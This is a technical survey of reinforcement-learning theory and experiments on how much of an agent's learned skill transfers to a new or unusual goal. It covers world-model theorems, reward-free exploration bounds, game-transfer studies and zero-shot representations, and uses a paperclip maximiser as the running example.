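The "paid once" argument for an agent that keeps an unusual goal begins with the claim that most skill is convergent, meaning useful for many different goals. For knowledge of the world, some theorems support this claim by showing that an agent that can pursue many goals must know a great deal about how its surroundings behave. Others count against it by showing that an agent with few goals needs to know much less.

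### Many goals require a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the probabilities of moving between states never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.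 For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

The proof recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever opens a gate on 30% of pulls. The agent has to pull it ten times and can aim for the gate to open either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 2, "more than two" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. When r is 3, "at most three" is better, with 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most" when r reaches 3, which happens only if the true probability is between about 26% and 36%. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%. An observer who repeats this for every state, action and outcome obtains the whole model without looking inside the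 agent.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which blurs the estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50%, this limits the error as follows, in percentage points:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
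| 0.9 | no useful limit | 22 | 7.1 |

So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it has some success with very long goals. Rare events are an exception. At depth 101, a perfect agent's estimate of a 1% chance could be off by 1.4 percentage points, so the agent doesn't have to know that the event is possible.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the models recovered from them. The models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information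 to recover a model.

This supports the claim that most skill is convergent, because an accurate model can in principle yield a good plan for any well-defined goal without further experience. Learning to do well at a suitable set of simple tasks could therefore give an agent all the knowledge it needs for a very strange goal. But the theorem is about the information an agent has, not the computation it needs to turn that information into a plan. A chess player who knows the rules has a perfect model of the game and may still play badly. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

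They combine this theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt to new environments, and conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose a warning light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of them triggers the other, but it needs to know this once an engineer disconnects one.

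### What an agent with one goal can leave out

An agent with a single goal might never face the range of goals that the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need a model. If one lever opens the gate 60% of the time and another 20%, the agent does best by always pulling the first. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%, so we can't infer the probabilities from its behaviour.

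A paperclip maximiser looks much further ahead than that, but it has only one final goal, so neither result settles its case. The older good regulator theorem, from 1970, is reputed to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but Richens and colleagues object that the theorem would count even a policy that takes the same action in every state as a model. Their own theorem could apply to the maximiser indirectly if, as Wentworth expects, a general planner handles its subgoals. That planner would have to model the parts of the world that those subgoals involve.

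Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an agent can leave out of its model. A planning agent judges a state by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, which is usually discounted. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and value function in the set. An agent that will use only those policies and value functions can choose the simplest of the equivalent models.

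For example, suppose a boat sails between ten docks, and each hour there is an even chance that the tide changes from high to low or back. A courier delivers parcels, and the tide makes no difference to the sailing. A mussel gatherer can work only at low tide. Say that being at a certain dock next hour is worth 6 to the courier at either tide, and to the gatherer 10 at low tide and nothing at high tide. If the tide is low now, the expected values are:

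| Model of the tide | Courier | Mussel gatherer |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of changing (true) | 6 | 5 |
| Never changes | 6 | 10 |

The false model is value equivalent to the true one for the courier, who could just as well ignore the tide, but it would badly mislead the gatherer.

How much more the gatherer has to learn depends on how the tide is connected to everything else. With four possible actions at each dock, a full table of the boat's movements contains 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent numbers. Treating every combination of dock and tide as a separate state raises this to 20 × 4 × 19 = 1,520. But an agent that realises the tide and the boat don't affect each other needs only two numbers beyond the 360, the chance that a high tide changes to low and the chance that a low tide changes to high. So a goal that depends on an unusual feature of the world adds little to what an agent has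 to learn if that feature is independent of everything else, and a lot if it interacts with everything the agent does.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models. The true model always remains in the set, and with enough policies and value functions it is the only one left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If the policies cover all five actions and the agent knows the rewards, ten sufficiently different value functions leave at most 1,000 degrees of freedom, and twenty leave none. After that, another goal requires no further knowledge of the world. But more states require more value functions, and any realistic environment has an enormous number of states.

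A value function that is a weighted sum of others already in the set also adds no new requirement. A model that works for the courier's and the gatherer's value functions therefore works for any weighted sum of the two. It also works when the agent reverses a goal, if the agent only re-evaluates its old policies, because the reversal just changes the sign of their values. But the best policy for the reversed goal is different and has its own value function. This is one reason the piece values in losing chess are not the ordinary chess values with a minus sign.

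In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) made practical use of weighted sums. Their agents learn how much of each relevant feature a policy will encounter, and store this separately from how much each feature is worth. If a route yields three parcels and two baskets of mussels, an agent that values parcels at 1 and mussels at −2 can immediately score the route at −1. In navigation tasks and with a simulated robotic arm, this method did significantly better than the alternatives when the rewards changed. The method can't help with a feature that the agent never recorded, and the agent may not have learned the best route for a new goal if no earlier goal gave it a reason to.

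An agent with limited capacity can benefit from leaving things out of its model. Grimm and colleagues show that a learner that tries to predict everything may settle on a model that is only roughly right, even when it has the capacity for one that is exactly right for its purpose. This result supports Millidge's argument for specialisation better than the no-free-lunch theorem does. But it applies to ordinary goals as well as unusual ones, so it doesn't by itself put an unusual goal at a disadvantage.

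### Games with a different aim

Soemers and colleagues' networks for ordinary Hex won no games of misère Hex, which reverses the aim, before retraining, whichever of five board sizes they had learned on. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this. When only the board size changed, a network trained on a 9×9 board won every game on a 13×13 board against a network trained on that size. The 9×9 network had the advantage of more training in the same 20 hours, because games on small boards are quicker. A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of the Japanese chess-like game shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi without retraining.

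The last layers of such a network turn its internal picture of the board into a choice of move and a forecast of the result. If the old aim affected only those layers, resetting them before retraining should remove the problem. The results, as win rates against a network trained only on the new game, were mixed:

| First game | Second game | Whole network kept | Last layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
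| Hex, 7×7 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 57% | 87% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 98% | 93% |
| Hex, 13×13 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 57% | 73% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 3% | 1% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 45% | 41% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 22% | 84% |

Resetting apparently helped in three cases, but small differences may mean little because similar training runs could turn out very differently. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count, were also retrained on ordinary Hex. On the 11×11 board, they won 6% of games in one set of runs and 42% in another, and on the 13×13 board they won none in either. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two rules for connecting stones may be too different. If so, a new concept can be as hard to learn as a new aim, since a misère player at least needs to recognise the same connections as an ordinary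 player.

Retraining used 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores for as long as the original training had. The experiments did not measure how much sooner the networks might have caught up, so the goal-specific training needed could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the original training to nearly all of it.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a much larger network, with 270 million parameters. It was trained on about 528 million positions to imitate Stockfish's moves, and it played without search. They then tested it on two variants absent from its training. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps checkmate as the goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture all of White's pieces instead of giving checkmate.

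| Game | Legal moves | Rating on Lichess | Share of players it outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 1178 | 8.4% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move evidently survived both changes, but most of its strategic skill disappeared in Horde. The new aim is probably not the main reason, because the network did better as Black, with the new aim, than as White, with the old aim and an unfamiliar army. But Black has a slight advantage in Horde, and an ordinary player's tendency to capture pieces also suits Black's aim, so an aim that punished captures would have been a harder test.

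*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) removed the need for strategy. It showed finished boards from four simple games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, to 14 models that process both images and text. The prompt stated either the normal rule or its reverse, for example that three in a row loses, and asked who had won or lost. Guessing would be right half the time. On the same boards, the models averaged 67.1% under the normal rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones.

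When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words, accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%, only 2.3 points below accuracy under the normal rules. Most of the gap returned when Alam explained that one made-up word meant a favourable outcome and the other an unfavourable one. The models could read the boards and apply an unfamiliar rule, but the idea of winning made them more likely to revert to the familiar one. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy to 85.0% under the normal rules and 74.1% under the reversed rules, and with the made-up words the gap almost vanished.

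Alam also trained two of the smaller models further. Training on one rule raised their accuracy under that rule but lowered it below the starting level under the other. Training on both rules in two games raised their accuracy under both rules in the other two games. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which general knowledge comes from competence at many goals. A model can treat its aim as a fact about the game if it has trained on only one, but after training on two it has to identify which applies.

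In a separate test, Alam shifted the models' internal activity in one of their last 12 layers towards the activity on matching examples. This restored some of the lost accuracy, so at least part of the error arises late in processing, after the model has read the board. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones may handle the reversal better. Naming the winner of a finished game is also far easier than learning to play for a new result.

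The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns against treating skill at one game as evidence of transfer to another, since a new game can change what actions mean as well as the objective. In one fairly successful case it describes, a model with 4 billion parameters learned two or three browser games from simple rule-following programs, then attempted the first task in two games it had not seen. It succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs of each game, while the comparison models succeeded in at most 19 and 12. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports transfer between Minesweeper and Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. It attributes this to a general ability to learn by reasoning and planning, not to knowledge of either game's rules.

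### Do different networks represent the world alike?

If networks trained for different purposes form similar internal representations of the world, those representations probably don't depend much on the purpose. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. As vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as close together and which as far apart. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

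One way to test this uses photographs with captions. A vision model turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each pair, a researcher finds the photograph's ten nearest neighbours among the photographs and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then counts how many pairs appear in both sets. With 1,001 pairs, two unrelated models would share 1% of neighbours by chance. Global measures instead compare the whole arrangement of points at once.

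Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can inflate similarity scores. On global measures, unrelated networks look more alike as they use more numbers to represent each item, unless the sample grows too. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

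After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local relationships. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when researchers measure similarity by counting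 shared neighbours.

Agreement about neighbours would still be useful to an agent with an unusual goal. An agent that wants paperclips benefits from knowing that staples are more like paperclips than teapots are, and it could get that knowledge from a network trained for something else. But such agreement may not mean that the networks represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy: a state that occurs whenever a horse is present, and also when a cow is present on a dark night, might represent "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Correlations between networks cannot show which, so the paper recommends studying what a network uses its representations for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution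 over events is not a representation that networks could converge on.

The finding most relevant to goals comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were similar mainly in the stages that process the input, and the similarity did not extend to the computation that turns the input into a decision. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from a shared design.

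None of these comparisons involves agents with very different final goals. The networks differ in what they process and how they learn, but most learned from pictures and text that people made for human purposes. Two networks may both distinguish a hundred breeds of dog because people care about dogs. An agent trained only to make paperclips might represent dogs crudely and distinguish kinds of wire that the other networks treat as the same.

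### Which skills carry over

The experiments mostly match the maze example, in which perception and knowledge of how the world responds to actions carry over best to a new goal, and judgements of how well things are going carry over worst. The chess network kept to the rules when its strategy failed, and Alam's models could read a board whatever the goal. But an agent learns this general knowledge only if its earlier goals gave it a reason to. Planning probably carries over too, although the networks that played without search could not show this. Concepts fall in between, because a new goal can use a concept the agent already has, as misère Hex uses connection, or need one the agent never formed.

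Whether the convergent part is most of what an agent learns depends on the environment. The rules of Hex fit into a paragraph, so nearly all of a Hex network's training goes into judging positions and choosing moves, which are the skills a new goal disrupts. Board games therefore probably exaggerate the goal-specific share. In the physical world, an agent has to learn far more about how things behave before it can plan anything, and it can reuse most of that knowledge for its next goal. The value-equivalence results suggest that as goals accumulate, an agent eventually needs no new knowledge about the world. They set no similar limit on the work of finding good policies, so an agent with a complete model of the world could still have a lot of work to do for each new goal.

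## What theory proves about learning before the goal is known

The "paid once" argument holds only if a general learner can find good policies for its own goal using few resources. Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, have studied a closely related problem: how much an agent must learn if it finds out its goal only after it has finished exploring. Their theorems quantify the difference between preparing for one goal and preparing for all of them.

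In these theorems, the world is a set of S states, such as the squares of a maze. At each step the agent chooses one of A actions, and the state and action together determine a reward between 0 and 1 and the probability of each possible next state. The full list of rewards represents the agent's goal. An episode lasts H steps, where H is the planning horizon, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in that time. A policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

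### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without seeing any rewards. In the second, it receives a list of rewards, perhaps chosen to be as challenging as possible, and must find a good enough policy using only its records from the first phase. The paper measures the difficulty of the problem by the number of episodes the agent needs in the first phase.

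Their method works like this:

1. For each state and each step, pretend that the only reward is for being in that state at that step, and learn policies that get there as often as possible.
2. Follow a mixture of these policies for many more episodes and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. When a list of rewards arrives, compute a good policy for the estimated model.

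Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, from the same year, reduced H⁵ to H⁴, and Ménard and colleagues then reduced it to H³. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the second reduction to a change in the bonus that draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. After n visits the bonus is proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the agent moves on from familiar places sooner. With a horizon of 10, going from H⁵ to H³ cuts the number of episodes a hundredfold.

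None of these improvements reduced the S² factor. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better in the worst case than about S²AH³/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its one goal from the start needs about SAH³/ε², according to a survey by Steier (2026), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. The two figures differ by a factor of S, so in a maze with 1,000 states, preparing for every goal takes about 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one. With 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and an ε of 0.2, the formulas give 100 million episodes for one known goal and 100 billion for all goals.

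### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose a traveller has a button that sends them to one of 1,000 islands, all about equally likely. The goal is to reach any of 500 particular islands, and the traveller wants to know how often the button does this. If they know beforehand which 500 islands count, they can typically estimate the frequency to within about one percentage point by pressing the button 2,500 times.

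Now suppose someone reads the traveller's records and then names the 500 islands that happened to come up most often. The estimate for those islands will be about 25 points too high. Reducing this error to one point takes about 1.6 million presses, because the records must be accurate for every possible set of islands at once. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound with many puzzles of this kind, placed at the ends of a branching path so that the agent has to solve each one separately.

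Guarding against a goal chosen to exploit errors in the agent's records takes the most presses. If someone writes down a million sets of islands before the traveller starts, about 60,000 presses are enough to keep the error for all of them to about one point. An unusual goal, such as wanting paperclips, is much more like one of these sets than like a goal chosen to exploit errors, because it has nothing to do with which measurements the agent happened to get wrong.

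Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this sort. Their algorithm, UCBZero, starts by treating every action as promising and lowers its opinion of an action as it tries it more often, so it keeps heading for whatever it knows least about. It never sees a reward while exploring. To prepare for N goals fixed in advance, it needs at most a multiple of

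(log N + ι) × SAH⁵/ε²

episodes, where ι is another logarithm, about 40 in the example of the maze if the agent may fail 5% of the time. Preparing for a thousand goals instead of one adds about 7 to the 40, which raises the bound by a sixth. A million goals raise it by a third. An agent that learned each goal separately would need a thousand or a million times as many episodes.

The logarithm reaches S only when the number of goals is exponential in the number of states. If each of 1,000 states is either wanted or unwanted, there are 2^1,000 possible goals, whose natural logarithm is 693. Preparing for a fixed list of goals is therefore nearly as demanding as preparing for every possible goal only if the list contains nearly all of them.

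Zhang and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent has to estimate each goal from noisy samples of its rewards. With enough goals, some will by chance look better or worse than they are. An agent that can state its goal exactly, as a paperclip counter presumably can, avoids this problem.

### One goal, known late or early

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, closed the remaining gap between the number of episodes needed for one known goal and for a fixed list of goals, at least for very fine accuracy. If the list is no longer than some fixed power of S, A and H, and the goals don't depend on the data, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for all of them, which is also the least that any method needs for one goal known from the start. An agent could therefore explore before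 learning its goal and need almost no extra episodes.

The condition on accuracy is severe. The bound contains a second term that outweighs the first unless ε is below 1/(S³A³H³), or about one in 64 trillion for the example of the maze. Ridel and Cohen reduced this term by running a single exploration algorithm on rewards that fade as the agent revisits a place, instead of restarting the algorithm again and again. Their threshold is 1/(SH), or one in 10,000. The figures below leave out constants and logarithms:

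| What the agent prepares for | Bound on episodes | With ε = 0.2 | With ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known goal | SAH³/ε² | 100 million | 400 trillion |
| A fixed list of goals, using UCBZero | SAH⁵/ε² | 10 billion | 40,000 trillion |
| A fixed list of goals, using the method of Ridel and Cohen | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 200 billion | 800 trillion |
| Every possible goal | S²AH³/ε² | 100 billion | 400,000 trillion |

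At the coarser accuracy, the newest guarantee for a fixed list of goals is no better than the one for every possible goal, and UCBZero's guarantee is the better choice. At the finer accuracy, the upper limit on episodes for a fixed list is about twice the limit for a single goal. An actual agent might need far fewer episodes than these limits.

None of the formulas in the table depends on which goal the agent has. In the worst case, an agent that knows it wants paperclips needs no more experience than one that knows it wants to hoard resources. Preparing for every goal takes more experience than preparing for one, and the ratio between them grows with the number of states. Doubling the size of the maze doubles the exploration needed for one known goal but quadruples the exploration needed to prepare for every goal. This is the difference Millidge had in mind between an agent built for one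 goal and one that can switch goals.

Preparing for any goal in advance can still be worthwhile. Steier describes the extra factor of S as experience that an agent gathers up front and spreads over later tasks. The total matches that of learning each goal from scratch after about S goals, or 1,000 in the maze. Once prepared, the agent needs only computation, and no further experience, to pursue a new goal, however odd it is.

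Two goals with the same worst case can still require different amounts of experience in a particular world. If one lever opens a gate 90% of the time and another 10%, an agent needs a few pulls to find the better one. If the figures are 51% and 49%, it needs thousands. Steier notes that bounds based on such gaps in success rate can be far smaller than the worst case. An unusual goal could depend on the second pair of levers, but so could an ordinary one, so how unusual a goal is does not determine how hard its choices are to tell apart.

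### Experience gathered for another goal

All of this assumes that the agent explores for itself. Many agents instead start with a record that somebody collected for another purpose. A courier's log, for example, may contain little information about the sandbanks where a mussel gatherer would spend most of the day.

Theorists measure the mismatch with a number called the concentrability coefficient, C*. It is roughly the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the best policy for the new goal would be in a situation to how often the record covers it. If the gatherer should spend half the day on a certain sandbank and the courier's log covers it 1% of the time, C* is at least 50. Li and colleagues report from earlier work that an agent that learns only from the record needs about SH³C*/ε² episodes of it. If the courier never visited the sandbank, C* is infinite, and Steier notes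 that no amount of such data is then enough without further assumptions.

When an agent learns from inherited experience, the amount it needs depends on its goal. C* is near 1 for a goal close to the one pursued when the record was made, but may be very large for a distant goal. An agent that is free to explore needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to learn one known goal from scratch, so it does better to ignore the record once C* exceeds A, the number of actions. By these formulas, an agent that has an unusual goal and can explore needs at most about A times as much experience as a rival whose record fits its goal perfectly.

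That penalty is modest with 4 actions and heavy with 10,000. It does not shrink as the number of states grows, because both requirements are proportional to S. This is one setting in which theory allows the handicap to persist as capability grows, but only if someone supplies the ordinary agent with a well-fitting record at every level of capability.

### What the bounds leave out

Jin and colleagues count episodes, not computation, and allow any standard planning method in the second phase. The simplest one works backwards from the last step, averaging over all possible next states for each state and action. In the maze this takes about S²AH, or 40 million, elementary operations per goal, which an ordinary computer performs in a moment. The third step of the "paid once" argument, that a new goal takes almost no extra work given an accurate model, is therefore true for a world of this size.

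The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of features. A world with 40 on-or-off features has about a trillion states, and one with 80 has more than a trillion trillion. No agent could visit them all even once, let alone plan over every pair. In worlds this large, agents need heuristics and these bounds stop being useful.

These guarantees can also be uninformative for goals that concern rarely reached states. The method of Jin and colleagues ignores any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), which is one in a million in the maze. If an agent cares only about being in such a state, its best possible expected reward is at most a hundred-thousandth. That is far less than ε, so every policy counts as good enough, including one that never tries to reach the state. The guarantee measures shortfalls on an absolute scale, and even the best policy may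 rarely achieve an unusual goal.

One way to handle many states is to describe them by d features and assume that both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in those features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a method for exploring without rewards under this assumption. It needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, a number that doesn't depend on S. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) goes further and shows that learning is no harder when the goal is unknown during exploration. Both results depend heavily on the linearity assumption. It requires every goal to be a weighted sum of the same features, so the agent never has to prepare for a goal that its features can't express.

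### Old policies and new goals

Barreto and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum to score an old policy for a new goal, applying it to stored feature counts called successor features. They combine several old policies with a rule called generalized policy improvement. In each situation, the agent takes the action that scores highest under any of its old policies. If one policy is good at crossing the north of a city and another at crossing the south, the agent can use each in its own part of the city. They prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best single old policy, apart from errors in the scores.

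They also prove how far the result can fall short of the best policy for the new goal. Let w be the new goal's weights and wⱼ those of the j-th goal the agent has already trained on. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + e)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the step before it, φ is the greatest length of the list of features in any situation, and e is the error in the scores. The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new goal to the nearest trained goal. An unusual goal in the sense of this inquiry is one for which that distance is large.

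If γ is 0.9, φ is 1, the scores are exact and each goal's weights have length 1, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The bound then limits the loss to 2 at a distance of 0.1, but at a distance of 1 it reaches 20 and guarantees nothing. A goal and its exact reverse are 2 apart, so an agent trained only on winning has no guarantee when its goal becomes losing.

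An agent could train on so many goals that any new goal would be close to at least one of them. The number of goals it needs rises steeply with the number of features. To come within 0.1 of every weight vector of length at most 1, it needs at least 1,000 trained goals if there are 3 features, and at least 10 billion if there are 10. A library of old policies therefore reduces the training needed for nearby goals, but covering all goals this way soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

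In practice agents do better than these limits suggest. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent had to collect objects of three classes while crossing four rooms, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. Its average reward was more than twice that of a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival did about twice as well as an agent without transfer. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching for 4 of 12 targets and also improved at reaching for the other 8. But the arm's features were its distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied a description of every goal in the test. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019) later restated the theory in terms of the largest difference between two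 goals' rewards in any situation. This measure is defined even for goals that no list of features can describe.

### One representation for all goals

An agent might learn its own features instead of relying on ones that a designer picks. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed a method for this called forward-backward representations. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is the time it spends in each place multiplied by the reward there, added up over all places. The agent learns two lists of numbers. The forward list, F, summarises where the agent will go from a given situation, and the backward list, B, summarises how it can get to a given place. Multiplying the two lists gives the approximate time the agent will spend in that place.

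When a goal arrives, the agent computes a short code z for it by multiplying the reward in each place by that place's B and averaging the results. It then takes whichever action gives the largest product of F and z, with no further training or planning. Touati and Ollivier proved that this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the agent has learned F and B perfectly. If this held in practice, adapting to a new goal would only require computing one average.

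A small example shows what goes wrong when the lists are too short. Suppose B contains a single number for each corner of a square, −1 for the two western corners and +1 for the two eastern ones. If the goal is to be in the east, the average, z, is positive and the agent goes east. If the goal is to be in the north, the western and eastern contributions cancel, so z is 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing a direction. If the goal is to reach only the north-east corner, the agent goes east but may stop at the south-east corner. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and that it tends to get long journeys right but be imprecise near the destination.

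Lists of about 100 numbers were enough for the navigation tasks in their experiments. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that a perfect representation needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. That is 4,000 for the maze and infinitely many for a world with continuous positions. With a shorter list, the agent's estimates will always be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards, even if the neural network is more powerful.

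They also found that training is difficult because the agent has to predict where its policies lead, but the policies depend on those predictions, so each keeps changing as the other changes. Their alternative learns only where one fixed policy leads, then improves on that policy by a single step for each new goal. In simple test problems its errors were 100,000 times smaller, and on ten harder control problems it performed 24% better on average without further training. It doesn't guarantee a perfect policy, since one step of improvement is often not enough, but it gives an agent a good starting point for further training on its particular goal.

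Later work reaches the same conclusion about which goals these agents handle badly. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that agents of this type are near-optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of their learned features. They found that a fairly simple training objective, predicting what comes next while keeping the features different from one another, can match or beat more elaborate ones. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the agent may lose crucial parts of the task when it fits its features to a new reward. If the reward is at right angles to all the features, the fit captures none of it.

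One way to fit the features to a reward is least squares, which minimises the average squared error. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this recovers the reward exactly if it is a weighted sum of the features. For any other reward, a fit can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the goal. If a goal gives a reward of 1 in just one state out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, a fit that predicts no reward anywhere misses the goal entirely, but its average squared error is only 0.001. Most discussions of paperclip maximisers are about narrow goals like this.

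Some goals are not sums of rewards. For example, an agent's goal might be to divide its time evenly between two rooms, so the value of another hour in one room depends on how long it has spent in the other. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for such goals, and proposes a variant that can handle them by allowing more random behaviour.

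An agent also has to know its goal before it can compute z. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot and Lefort, 2026) considers agents that can discover their rewards only by trial and error, for instance from a user's reactions. Such an agent must explore again after its general training, although it can use what it has learned to explore well. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that tracked its uncertainty about the reward. The agent identified an unfamiliar reward and performed well on it within a handful of episodes. An agent that already has an explicit description of its goal can skip this exploration.

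An agent can do better on goals that the features fit badly by learning longer lists, or by training further once it knows the goal. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* uses further training, and one of its two algorithms trains a small correction for whatever the fit left out. Touati and Ollivier also suggest using advance knowledge of what the goals will depend on. In their version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they assumed that only the player's position would matter, so B only needed to describe that position. This favours expected goals over unexpected ones, because B would contain no information about the colour of the ghosts, for example, if a goal turned out to depend on it.

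The training isn't entirely free of goals either. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free", because the agent practises on randomly drawn codes that each stand for a goal. How easily the agent takes up a new goal later therefore depends partly on which goals it practised.

### Starting from the best place

No short representation serves every goal perfectly, so an agent might settle for one from which it can reach any goal without too much further learning. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines a popular family of methods that teach an agent a set of skills with no reward. These methods encourage skills that are distinct enough for an observer to guess which one the agent is using from where it goes. In a house, the agent might learn one skill that takes it to the attic and another that takes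 it to the cellar.

The paper proves that every skill learned in this way is the best policy for some reward, but that the skills don't cover every reward. For example, the agent may never learn to stay in the hall, because it passes through the hall on its way to everywhere else and being there reveals little about which skill it is using. If its goal were later to stay in the hall, it would have to learn to do so then.

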